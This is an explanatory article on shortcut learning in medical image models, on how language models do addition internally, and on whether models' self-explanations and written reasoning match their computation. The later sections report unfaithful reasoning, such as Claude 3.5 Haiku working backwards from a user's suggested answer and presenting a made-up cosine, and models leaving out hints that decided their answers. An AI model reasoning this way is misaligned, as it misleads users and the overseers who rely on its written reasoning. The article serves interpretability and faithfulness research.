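A study of cancer models shows how much a shortcut can contribute to accuracy. Laboratories test tumours for biomarkers, molecular features such as gene mutations that help doctors choose a treatment, and developers hope to predict these from microscope images instead. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examined such models using more than 8,000 patient samples from breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancers, according to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk "Shortcut Learning"*. For certain biomarkers, the models were just over 80 percent accurate, compared with about 75 percent for a prediction from tumour grade alone, which pathologists already assess by eye.

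The researchers then tested the models within narrower groups, such as patients with high-grade breast cancers, and accuracy fell substantially. A model might predict a mutation in the BRAF gene from signs of another abnormality that often accompanies it, and fail when the two occur separately. Testing within groups reveals this problem because it holds the accompanying feature fixed. Dawood and colleagues conclude that the models cannot yet replace molecular tests, though doctors could cautiously use them to decide which patients to test first.

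Developers now have tools for finding shortcuts before a model reaches patients. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* offers free software that checks X-ray collections for problems before training. *SHORTKIT-ML* is a toolkit for detecting shortcuts in the internal representations of image models. Neither tool can identify a treatment that is missing from the data.

There is less evidence that such checks routinely stop bad models. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* lists shortcut learning among the barriers to clinical use and warns that larger datasets can preserve confounding, which more capable models may exploit more efficiently. van Amsterdam and colleagues report that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, which was good in the original pneumonia models.

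## How language models add numbers

Many researchers who look for circuits in language models start with addition, because the right answers are beyond dispute and mathematicians can already explain why a method of adding numbers works. But nobody knew whether the models had learned the column method taught at school, memorised a table of sums, or done something else.

### Finding the parts that do the sum

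A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The model makes each token's probability proportional to e^logit, so a token whose logit is one point higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. Llama3-8B, a Meta model with about 8 billion weights, has a single token for each whole number below 1,000, so after "187 + 67 =" it has to produce 254 as its next token, without writing out any working.

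At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each of its 32 layers adds to that list. The attention heads in a layer copy information from one position to another. The rest of the layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), contains about 14,000 neurons that work on one position at a time. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern in the list by adding a fixed list multiplied by the strength of its response. This can raise the scores of tokens for certain numbers.

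Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used activation patching to find which parts matter for arithmetic. They studied Llama3-8B, its larger relative Llama3-70B, and two older models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. The method needs two prompts with different answers, such as "226 − 68 =" (158) and "21 + 17 =" (38):

1. Run the model on "21 + 17 =" and store the output of every component.
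2. Run it on "226 − 68 =" and note the probabilities of 158 and 38.
3. Run "226 − 68 =" again, but replace one component's output with the stored one.
4. Measure how far the probability of 158 has fallen and that of 38 has risen.

If P is a probability before the replacement and P* the same probability after it, the component's effect is:

effect = ½ × [ (P*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P*(158)) / P*(158) ]

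For example, if the probability of 38 rose from 0.01 to 0.05 and that of 158 fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the effect would be ½ × (4 + 1) = 2.5. A component that changes neither probability has an effect of zero.

The researchers averaged this effect over 100 prompts for each of the four operations, all of which the model answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, six attention heads were enough for addition. Three of them, which the model also uses for the other operations, copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. A probe could read the answer reliably only at that position, from layer 16 onwards.

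To check this circuit, they replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's average over all arithmetic prompts. They then measured how much of the right answer's score remained, on a scale where 1 is the intact model and 0 is a model with every component averaged. The circuit scored 0.96. The scale compares the right answer's score with the highest score, so a wrong number could still come out slightly ahead, and 0.96 doesn't mean that 96 percent of the answers stayed right.

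### A bag of heuristics

Patching single neurons narrowed the search further. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough, for a total of 3,200 for each operation. Nikankin and colleagues then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers up to 300, and compared the plots with a list of simple rules. They counted a neuron as matching a rule if at least 60 percent of the prompts expected under that rule were among those that activated the neuron most strongly. By this standard, 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one rule.

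| Kind of rule | What the neuron responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | A number within an interval | A subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | A number with a given remainder | An operand that leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits in certain places | A result ending in 64 |
| Identical operands | Two equal numbers | A subtraction whose result is 0 |
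| Several results | A few unrelated answers (division only) | A quotient of 4, 5 or 7 |

Rules about the result usually directly raise the scores of answers that fit them, while rules about one operand mostly supply information to neurons in later layers. Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics", meaning that the model adds together the contributions of many narrow rules to reach the answer instead of using a single general algorithm.

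The sum 187 + 67 shows how this can work. One real neuron in the last layer of Llama3-8B mainly promotes the numbers 250 to 259. Another, in layer 17, responds to operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, as both 187 and 67 do. The table adds the contributions of four rules like these, with invented strengths.

| Candidate answer | Between 240 and 270 (+2) | Tens digit is 5 (+1) | Remainder 4 after division by 5 (+2) | Even (+1) | Total |
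|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **254** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | **6** |
| 259 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 244 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 252 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 154 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

No single rule picks out 254, but no other number satisfies all four. Without the rule for even numbers, 254 and 259 would tie.

Each rule needs only a crude calculation. The rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to place their sum between 240 and 270. The sum is even because both numbers are odd, and it leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5 because each number leaves a remainder of 2. An even number with that remainder must end in 4, and only one number from 250 to 259 does. The rules work because of this fact about whole numbers, but the researchers did not look for a representation of it in the model.

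### What happens when neurons go missing

To test whether the rules produce the answers, Nikankin and colleagues set the activity of chosen neurons to zero, which researchers call ablation. When they ablated all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on prompts covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95 percent, and fell less on other prompts. One would expect some accuracy to remain if several rules support every answer.

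The researchers also removed neurons belonging to several rules that applied to the same prompt. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. In copies of Pythia-6.9B saved during training, removing 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage examined. The model had therefore relied on such rules at least since the first copy that could do arithmetic well, rather than switching to them later.

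In a small sample, more neurons had rules that applied to the prompts Llama3-8B got wrong than to those it got right, so a shortage of rules did not cause the errors. But the applicable neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score on the prompts it got wrong.

The match between neurons and rules is weaker evidence than the ablations. People wrote the catalogue of rules, which includes many intervals and remainders, and a neuron needs only a 60 percent overlap with one of them to count as a match. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the human bias in these categories and warn that models reading numbers one digit at a time might work differently. Their account also explains only correct answers, and on sums with numbers up to 300, GPT-J was right just 23 percent of the time and Pythia 30 percent, compared with 97 percent for Llama3-8B.

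### The helix and the clock

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) propose something much closer to a single algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With smaller numbers and extra instructions in the prompt, even GPT-J got 80.5 percent right.

They found that the models represent a number partly as a position along a line and partly as positions on several dials. On a dial with ten marks, 36 points to mark 6, and so does 46. A line combined with one such dial forms a helix, like a spiral staircase on which numbers ten apart stand directly above each other. The full formula uses dials with 2, 5, 10 and 100 marks:

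representation of a = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The formula has nine terms, one for the line and two for each dial. C is a table of weights, fitted to the data, that converts these terms into the thousands of numbers in the model's internal list.

Addition then amounts to turning each dial by the first number and again by the second. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. For 36 + 59, the dials read as follows:

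| Marks on the dial | Position of 36 | Position of 59 | Position after both turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1, so the sum is odd |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0, so it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 9 | 5, so it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36 | 59 | 95 |

The other dials can help catch errors on the 100-mark dial, whose marks are only 3.6 degrees apart. A little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but both of those numbers fall on the opposite mark from 95 on the two-mark dial.

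The main evidence comes from a variant of activation patching in which Kantamneni and Tegmark inserted the values their helix formula gives for a number, instead of a stored activation. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's score by 7.21 points at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the real activation. A standard statistical summary that also had nine dimensions raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. Removing the helix from the representation hurt performance about as much as removing the whole representation.

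They also traced the calculation through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

The middle step is the least understood. A network stores sines and cosines rather than angles, so it needs something like the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use such identities but could not find the calculation in the model. The helix for the sum also explained less of what happens in Llama than in the other two models. For integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, the helix did worse than the statistical summary, so the models may represent numbers in other ways too.

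Researchers at Anthropic found a related division of labour in 2025, when they traced 36 + 59 through the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimated the sum, and a parallel path computed its last digit. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) describes this as a separation of coarse and fine-grained processing. For example, if the estimate is 92 and is never off by more than 4, the answer lies between 88 and 96, and 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. Neither path needs to carry a digit, although Haiku describes carrying when asked about its method.

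### Two accounts of the same neurons

Nikankin and colleagues regard the wave-like features behind the dials as only part of a more complex mechanism. Kantamneni and Tegmark list the bag of heuristics among earlier explanations and argue for an algorithm. But a neuron that responds to remainders after division by 5 fits both descriptions, since a remainder is a position on a dial. A neuron that responds to a range of numbers could also fit both, since a short stretch of a dial with many marks looks like an interval.

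*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how the accounts fit together. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2 percent of that layer's MLP, that do much of the model's addition. Removing them cut accuracy on sums of numbers up to 100 from 95 to 24 percent. Removing all the other neurons in that MLP instead left accuracy at 86 percent.

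The 28 neurons fall into groups, one for each of the dials with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 marks. When the model works out a future time of day, one part of a neuron in the five-mark group responds if the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other part responds if the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The neuron combines these tests into a narrow rule like those in Nikankin and colleagues' catalogue. But each neuron in the group also pushes the dial in a particular direction, and the pushes add up to an arrow that points to the sum.

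In this model, then, the rules and the dials largely describe the same addition mechanism at different levels. Researchers still disagree about how well organised it is. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of unrelated rules, whereas Feucht and colleagues found groups that work together on separate dials. The 2026 evidence suggests more organisation than "bag of heuristics" implies, but it covers only addition in one model.

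The dials also predict particular errors. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons for odd and even numbers, probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours. When they transferred the activity for a sum of 14 from a calendar question into an ordinary addition, the model sometimes answered 114. They suggest that calendar sums are too small to need a hundreds digit, so the transferred activity doesn't specify one.

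Feucht and colleagues experimented mainly with calendar questions. To answer "what month is six months after August?", Llama adds 8 and 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. They tested this by inserting the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into other questions about months. The model then answered February about as often as it answers ordinary questions about months correctly. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months in a circle, and a probe could confirm that the circle was present in Llama, but the model did not use it for the addition.

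Llama gets many questions such as "what month is twenty months after October?" wrong. Feucht and colleagues applied the same technique to month questions that Llama had answered wrongly, transferring its internal state into an addition prompt. In 63 percent of cases the model then produced the correct sum (30 in the October example), so it had added correctly but failed to turn the sum into a month.

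### Symbols, words, code and units

A model's arithmetic also depends on how the problem is written. Llama-3-8B solves 75 percent of a set of multiplications when they are written in symbols, 97 percent when they are written as Python code and 65 percent when they are written as word problems. Naganna and colleagues asked whether each format has its own circuit. They ranked the neurons in three Llama models separately for each format and found a small set shared across formats. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer.

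They then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in symbols, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97 percent of the failures for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, it repaired 80 to 85 percent, while copying the activity of the same number of random neurons repaired almost none.

Naganna and colleagues conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from a separate circuit. Their result shows that the formats store answers in a compatible form, but it does not explain why the failed run went wrong. The successful run already contained the right answer, so copying its activity into the failed run supplies that answer.

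Averaged over the four operations, only 30.6 percent of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same families of rules in all three formats. Addition had the highest agreement, at 53.9 percent. Partial agreement was much higher, with an average overlap of 0.75 between the rule families in any two formats, where 1 means identical. A neuron's label therefore depends partly on the prompts researchers use to assign it.

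Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, turned to a task where crude rules conflict. They asked seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. The exact method is to convert both lengths to the same unit. In logarithms to base 10, the margin between them is:

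log 110 − log 1.2 + log 0.01 − log 1 ≈ 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04

The negative sign means that 1.2 m is longer, and the small size means that the two lengths are nearly equal. If a model instead weighs the number and the unit as separate cues, the cues conflict here, because the larger number is on the left and the larger unit is on the right.

The models were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was close to zero. Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model prefers one answer. For one Qwen3 model comparing metric lengths, the table gives the R² of each prediction, which is the share of the variation in that preference it accounts for. Close comparisons have a margin of at most 0.2 either way, which means one length is less than about 1.6 times the other.

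| What the prediction uses | R², all comparisons | R², close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin after conversion | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Which number and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| The same cues, with rough sizes of the differences | 0.836 | 0.749 |

When two lengths are close, the exact difference between them predicts almost nothing about the model's preference, while the crude cues still predict most of it. Changing the model's internal representations of these cues shifted its answers in the expected direction, and did so more reliably than changing its representations of the converted lengths. This fits the definition of a heuristic well, since the cues usually agree and lead to errors mainly when they conflict. However, Sasaki and colleagues did not identify the circuit, and they studied only short answers. A model that writes out the conversion first may do better.

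### How long the explanation has to be

A full account of the bag of heuristics, with one line for each of the 3,200 neurons for addition, would fill 80 pages at 40 lines a page. The rules still compress the task, since a table of all sums of two numbers from 0 to 300 would need 90,601 entries. But explaining why such rules work takes only a few sentences about sizes and remainders.

In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proposed the length of a proof as a measure of understanding. One way to prove that a small network gets at least 95 percent of its answers right is to run it on every possible input, which requires no insight but takes many steps. Someone who understands the network's mechanism can deal with many inputs in a single step and write a shorter proof. In experiments on very small networks that pick the largest number from a list, shorter proofs were associated with more understanding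 of the mechanism. The Alignment Research Center is looking for a formal notion of explanation that is less strict than proof.

Later work on modular addition shows that a long list sometimes has a short description. Modular addition is the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 on a 12-hour clock gives 2. Some small networks trained on this task use an algorithm that researchers named Pizza, an alternative to the Clock algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite a follow-up by Yip and colleagues, including Gross, which found that the neurons in the Pizza network's MLP together carry out numerical integration, a standard way of approximating an area by adding up small pieces. One sentence saying this can replace much of a neuron-by-neuron description. The 80 pages of addition rules may therefore be longer than the explanation has to be, and the dials already shorten it considerably.

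### Whether another explanation would fit

The Clock and Pizza algorithms give the same answers, so researchers cannot tell from correct answers alone which one a network uses. Examining the network's internals helps, but the results may still fit more than one explanation. Suppose a model has two groups of neurons, each able to produce the right sum without the other. A researcher who keeps only one group will find it sufficient, whichever group it is. Removing either group alone leaves the answers unchanged, so the researcher might wrongly conclude that the removed group plays no part.

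Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that this is a general problem in research on the insides of language models. Removing a circuit can show that it affects the answers on the prompts tested, but not that it is the only circuit that would pass the test or that it will matter on other prompts. They recommend that researchers state which quantity they are measuring, which interventions they allow, and which explanations would fit the same results.

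The early ablations in the addition studies fit both a set of unrelated rules and a set of dials. Feucht and colleagues could conclude more because they also measured the direction in which each neuron pushes the result. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

### The case against short explanations

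Some critics doubt that explanations of this kind will ever extend to the decisions people most want explained. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) criticizes mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to break networks down into understandable mechanisms. It argues that an advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a useful explanation has to fit into about a paragraph. If such a paragraph existed, the model could probably be far smaller. Much of a network's complexity handles unusual cases that no simple rule covers. A summary loses these cases, and many of the risks lie in them.

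The commentary also notes that Google DeepMind scaled back work on one leading method in March 2025 after disappointing results. In 2023, its researchers spent months studying how a 70-billion-parameter model did a single task, but their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. AI Frontiers recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than molecules.

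Researchers have answered such doubts in different ways. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for more work on interpretability a month before the commentary appeared, and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Joshi and colleagues accept that findings often fail to generalise, but they blame this on claims that go beyond the evidence and think better methods can fix it. They also describe a "pragmatic" movement whose members judge methods by measurable results and put less weight on explaining the model.

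The results on addition count partly against the commentary. An explanation of one skill can be much shorter than the whole model, because the model has many other skills. Twenty-eight neurons in one layer account for a large part of how Llama adds, and the dials describe what those neurons do together. Feucht and colleagues needed both neurons and larger patterns, so choosing between them also proved unnecessary.

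But the same experiment supports the warning about unusual cases. When only the 28 neurons remained active in that MLP, most of the loss of accuracy came from sums in which both numbers were large, so the short explanation was weakest at the edge of the range.

Addition is also unusually easy to explain, because researchers already knew the mathematics and could recognise the remainders and dials. Deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian is harder. The commentary quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could do that, the problem would have been solved long ago. A researcher who takes apart a network for that task has no known rules to look for.

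## What language models say about how they reached an answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had found that 36 + 59 is 95, the model described the method taught at school, in which it added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Its circuit instead estimates the sum on one path and finds the last digit on another. The researchers found the same parts at work when they traced the circuit inside this conversation, so the model had not switched to carrying because the question came in ordinary English.

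### Why the explanation and the circuit differ

In its first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. Giving a high probability to the right answer to a sum lowers the loss, whichever circuit produces the answer. So does giving a high probability to words such as "carry the 1" in someone's account of adding two numbers. But nothing in this training rewards the model for making its account of adding match the circuit it uses to add. The accounts it learns from couldn't have described that circuit, because people wrote them before it existed.

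Anthropic suggests this as a possible reason for Haiku's answer. If so, two models trained on the same text would describe the same schoolbook method even if their circuits were quite different. Later training on people's ratings of answers doesn't obviously help, because the raters can't see the circuit either.

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour in a similar way, by drawing on common beliefs about cause and effect. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they did not mention its position when asked for their reasons. The psychologists also found that people's stated reasons often resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only heard the situation described.

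That comparison with outsiders is also a useful test for language models. If an outsider with the same information could have produced a model's self-report, the report's accuracy is not evidence that the model has special access to its own workings.

### Preferences that nobody could guess

A model that reports preferring flats with high ceilings may be right only because most people prefer them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this problem by giving models random preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom always faced the same kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats. The options differed in five attributes, and a computer drew a weight between −100 and +100 for each one. The character then took the option with the higher score:

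score = w₁·a₁ + w₂·a₂ + w₃·a₃ + w₄·a₄ + w₅·a₅

Each w is an attribute's weight, and each a is the option's value for that attribute, put on a common scale. Ignoring the other three attributes, suppose Macbeth's weights are −40 for floor area and +70 for ceiling height. A flat with values of 0.8 and 0.2 scores −32 + 14 = −18, and one with values of 0.3 and 0.9 scores −12 + 63 = 51, so Macbeth takes the second one.

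The researchers fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices by each character. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. These examples contained the choices but never the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models were actually using. In separate conversations that included no choices, they asked each model how heavily it would weigh each attribute, so it couldn't infer the weights from its own choices.

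The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| What the researchers compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used and the random weights behind the training choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights reported and weights used | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Weights reported by the original model and weights used by the fine-tuned one | 0.10 | −0.01 |

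The bottom row is the control for guessing. The original models were trained on the same human text but not on the characters' choices, and their reports were almost useless. A correlation of 0.54 is still modest, since the reports account for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights used.

For the third row, the researchers trained the models on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The gain also carried over to 100 new characters the models had learned nothing about in fine-tuning, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. For GPT-4o, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71. This result is weaker evidence of inside access, because the model could use common sense both to make Jean Valjean's choices and to report on them.

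Plunkett and colleagues mention that the best result for people in a similar task is about 0.80, so people are not always as wrong about their reasons as the stocking shoppers were. They also acknowledge that they did not test whether the models introspect. Training the models to choose as Macbeth would may have also taught them to describe Macbeth's tastes, without any link between the description and the computation behind a particular choice.

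### Training a model to explain itself

Li, Guo and colleagues applied the outsider test in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They used standard research tools to collect facts about a model, then trained a copy of that model and a different model to state those facts. If the copy learns to do this better, it probably benefits from something inside it that the other model lacks.

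One set of questions covered activation patching. The model completed "Paris is the capital of" with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of", and the explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. In another set, the model answered multiple-choice questions followed by a hint such as "Hint: A", and the explaining model had to predict whether the answer would change without the hint. The researchers balanced these questions so that the hint changed the answer about half the time.

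The table shows how often each explaining model was completely right about Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba.

| Explaining model | Effect of patching | Effect of the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The trained copy beat the trained outsider on both tasks, by a wide margin for hints. But a copy can easily answer the hint question by working out what it would answer with and without the hint and comparing the two. This requires having the same mechanism, but not any information about how the mechanism works. Plunkett and colleagues raise this objection to earlier work in which models predicted their own outputs.

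Li and colleagues also had models describe what kinds of text activate particular directions inside the target model, Llama-3.1-8B. Another model scored how well each description matched a reference description, out of 100. The trained copy of the target scored 76.2 and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77.0, and its lead over the trained copy is small enough to be chance. A model therefore need not be the target itself to have this kind of access, as long as its internal representations are similar enough. Size mattered less than this similarity. Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, or 74.1 after the researchers fitted a translation between its activations and the smaller model's.

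The untrained models did badly throughout, so even where models have the access, they do not automatically report accurately. Because the training answers come from research tools, a model trained on them will also learn the tools' mistakes. Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations with more rigorous methods whenever much depends on them.

### Planting a concept and asking about it

Fine-tuning changes the model whose reports researchers want to test. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the activations of several Claude models without changing their weights. He recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words to get a pattern for "dust". He then added this pattern to the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the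 thought was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept correctly. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In the prompt used in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a 2026 follow-up, the researcher tells the model that half the trials are controls.

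The order of detection and naming matters because an injected pattern can push the model to write a particular word. If researchers inject the pattern for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about" and then "love" because the pattern has made that the most probable next word. The answer would be accurate even if nothing in the model had represented the fact that the pattern was there.

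Lindsey tested two other reasons the success rate might be misleading. First, an injection might make the model more likely to answer yes to any question, so he injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which it normally answers no. It did not answer yes more often. Second, the pattern might push the model towards yes because that answer lets it write about the concept, so he changed the prompt so that the model would write about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected the injection in 18 percent of 50 trials.

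These controls make simple guessing an unlikely explanation, but the ability is fragile. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had detected the concept. In another case, after an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and added that the ocean remained calm. Even in successful trials, it often described how the thought felt, and the experiment had no way to check those descriptions.

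Reporting that a concept is active is also much easier than describing a computation. A model might detect an injected pattern for "95" without having access to the steps it normally uses to reach 95.

### Whether written reasoning mentions the hint

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, may not accurately record how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test this by asking a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer when given the hint, the hint made the difference, and faithful reasoning should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues ran this test on reasoning models in 2025. Li and colleagues report that the models' reasoning left out hints that had decided their answers.

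A model that leaves out the hint might still be able to report its influence if asked. Plunkett and colleagues distinguish between what models mention unprompted and what they can report. But when Li and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-8B, it predicted that the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, when the true figure was about half. The model may therefore leave out hints partly because it lacks ready access to their influence, and not only out of habit.

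Anthropic's researchers traced how a user's hint affected the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. One problem required the model to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate on its own, and multiply the result by 5. The user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. The true value, in radians, is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the written steps changed to fit it. In an easier problem that required the square root of 64, the model computed 8 whatever the user suggested, and its written reasoning matched its internal computation.

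The same model can write faithful reasoning for one problem and unfaithful reasoning for another, in the same confident style. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of reasoning models, describes earlier evidence that faithfulness depends jointly on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. It cites a test in which three models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1) were substantially more faithful than comparable models not trained to reason at length. That test used only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user, and all three models date from early 2025 or before, so the result may not hold for current ones.

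Planted hints are artificial, and a model might not mention them because it treats them as part of the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looks for unfaithful reasoning in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. Models trained to reason at length were again more faithful, but not completely faithful.

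Researchers can also cut the written reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the final answer changes. If an inserted mistake leads to a wrong answer, the written steps helped produce it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably reached it some other way. Even reasoning that passes this test can omit something important, such as where a starting assumption came from. *Lie to Me* reports that other researchers measure "monitorability" separately from faithfulness, because a model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors.

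### The part of a model that it can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues partly explain why models can report some internal states and not others in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They found that recent Claude models keep a small set of representations they can readily put into words, alongside a much larger amount of processing they can't. Anthropic's July 2026 summary, *A global workspace in language models*, compares this to the way people can describe a plan they are making but not how their brain controls their breathing.

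To find the set, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activations ÷ change in activations at this layer)

J is a table of numbers. Multiplying a layer's activations by J and then applying the model's usual last step for scoring tokens gives a list of words that those activations tend to make the model write sooner or later. Averaging over many prompts identifies what the model is generally disposed to write, rather than what it happens to write in one text.

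In the middle layers, about 25 of these word-like representations are active at a time. They account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they control what the model reports. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it, the representation of soccer was active just before the answer. When they replaced it with the representation of rugby, the model answered "Rugby".

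To check that the set is special, the researchers split the representation of each concept into the part inside the set, typically 6 or 7 percent of the variation, and the part outside. They then swapped one concept for another using only one part at a time, with changes of equal size. Swapping the inside part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the outside part. The outside part's effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the set.

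Some steps of silent reasoning also appear in the set. For "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7", the intermediate results 21 and 42 appear there in the order they are calculated, followed by the answer, 49. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appears, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. A model could in principle report such a step faithfully.

Other computations run outside the set. When a model continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it has to track how many characters each line contains. The researchers gave Claude the same passage with different tasks, then replaced any number in the forties in the set with the corresponding number in the sixties. The table shows the results.

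| Task | Numbers in the set? | Normal result | Result after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text | No | Line breaks in about the right place | No change |
| Give the length of the line | Yes | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that length in words | Yes | F | S |

The model used the line length in all three tasks, but it brought the number into the set only when the task required it to report the number or operate on it further. This pattern held across eleven passages.

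A heuristic can therefore run outside the set, and the model can still report some of the quantities it uses when asked. The reported length is only one such quantity. A description of the heuristic would have to include how the network counts characters and decides that the next word won't fit. If the remainder rules that Llama uses for addition work the same way, a model might be able to report that a number leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, but still describe carrying when asked how it adds.

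A second experiment shows that a model's report can differ from its behaviour even when the information is in the set. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked, the model said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The report and the writing relied on different representations, so a model's correct report that a text is Spanish doesn't explain how it continues in Spanish.

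The method behind these findings detects only concepts that a single token can name, and no single token names "leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5". A model could still be able to report such a rule even if it is missing from the list of words. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their set only approximately captures what a model can report.

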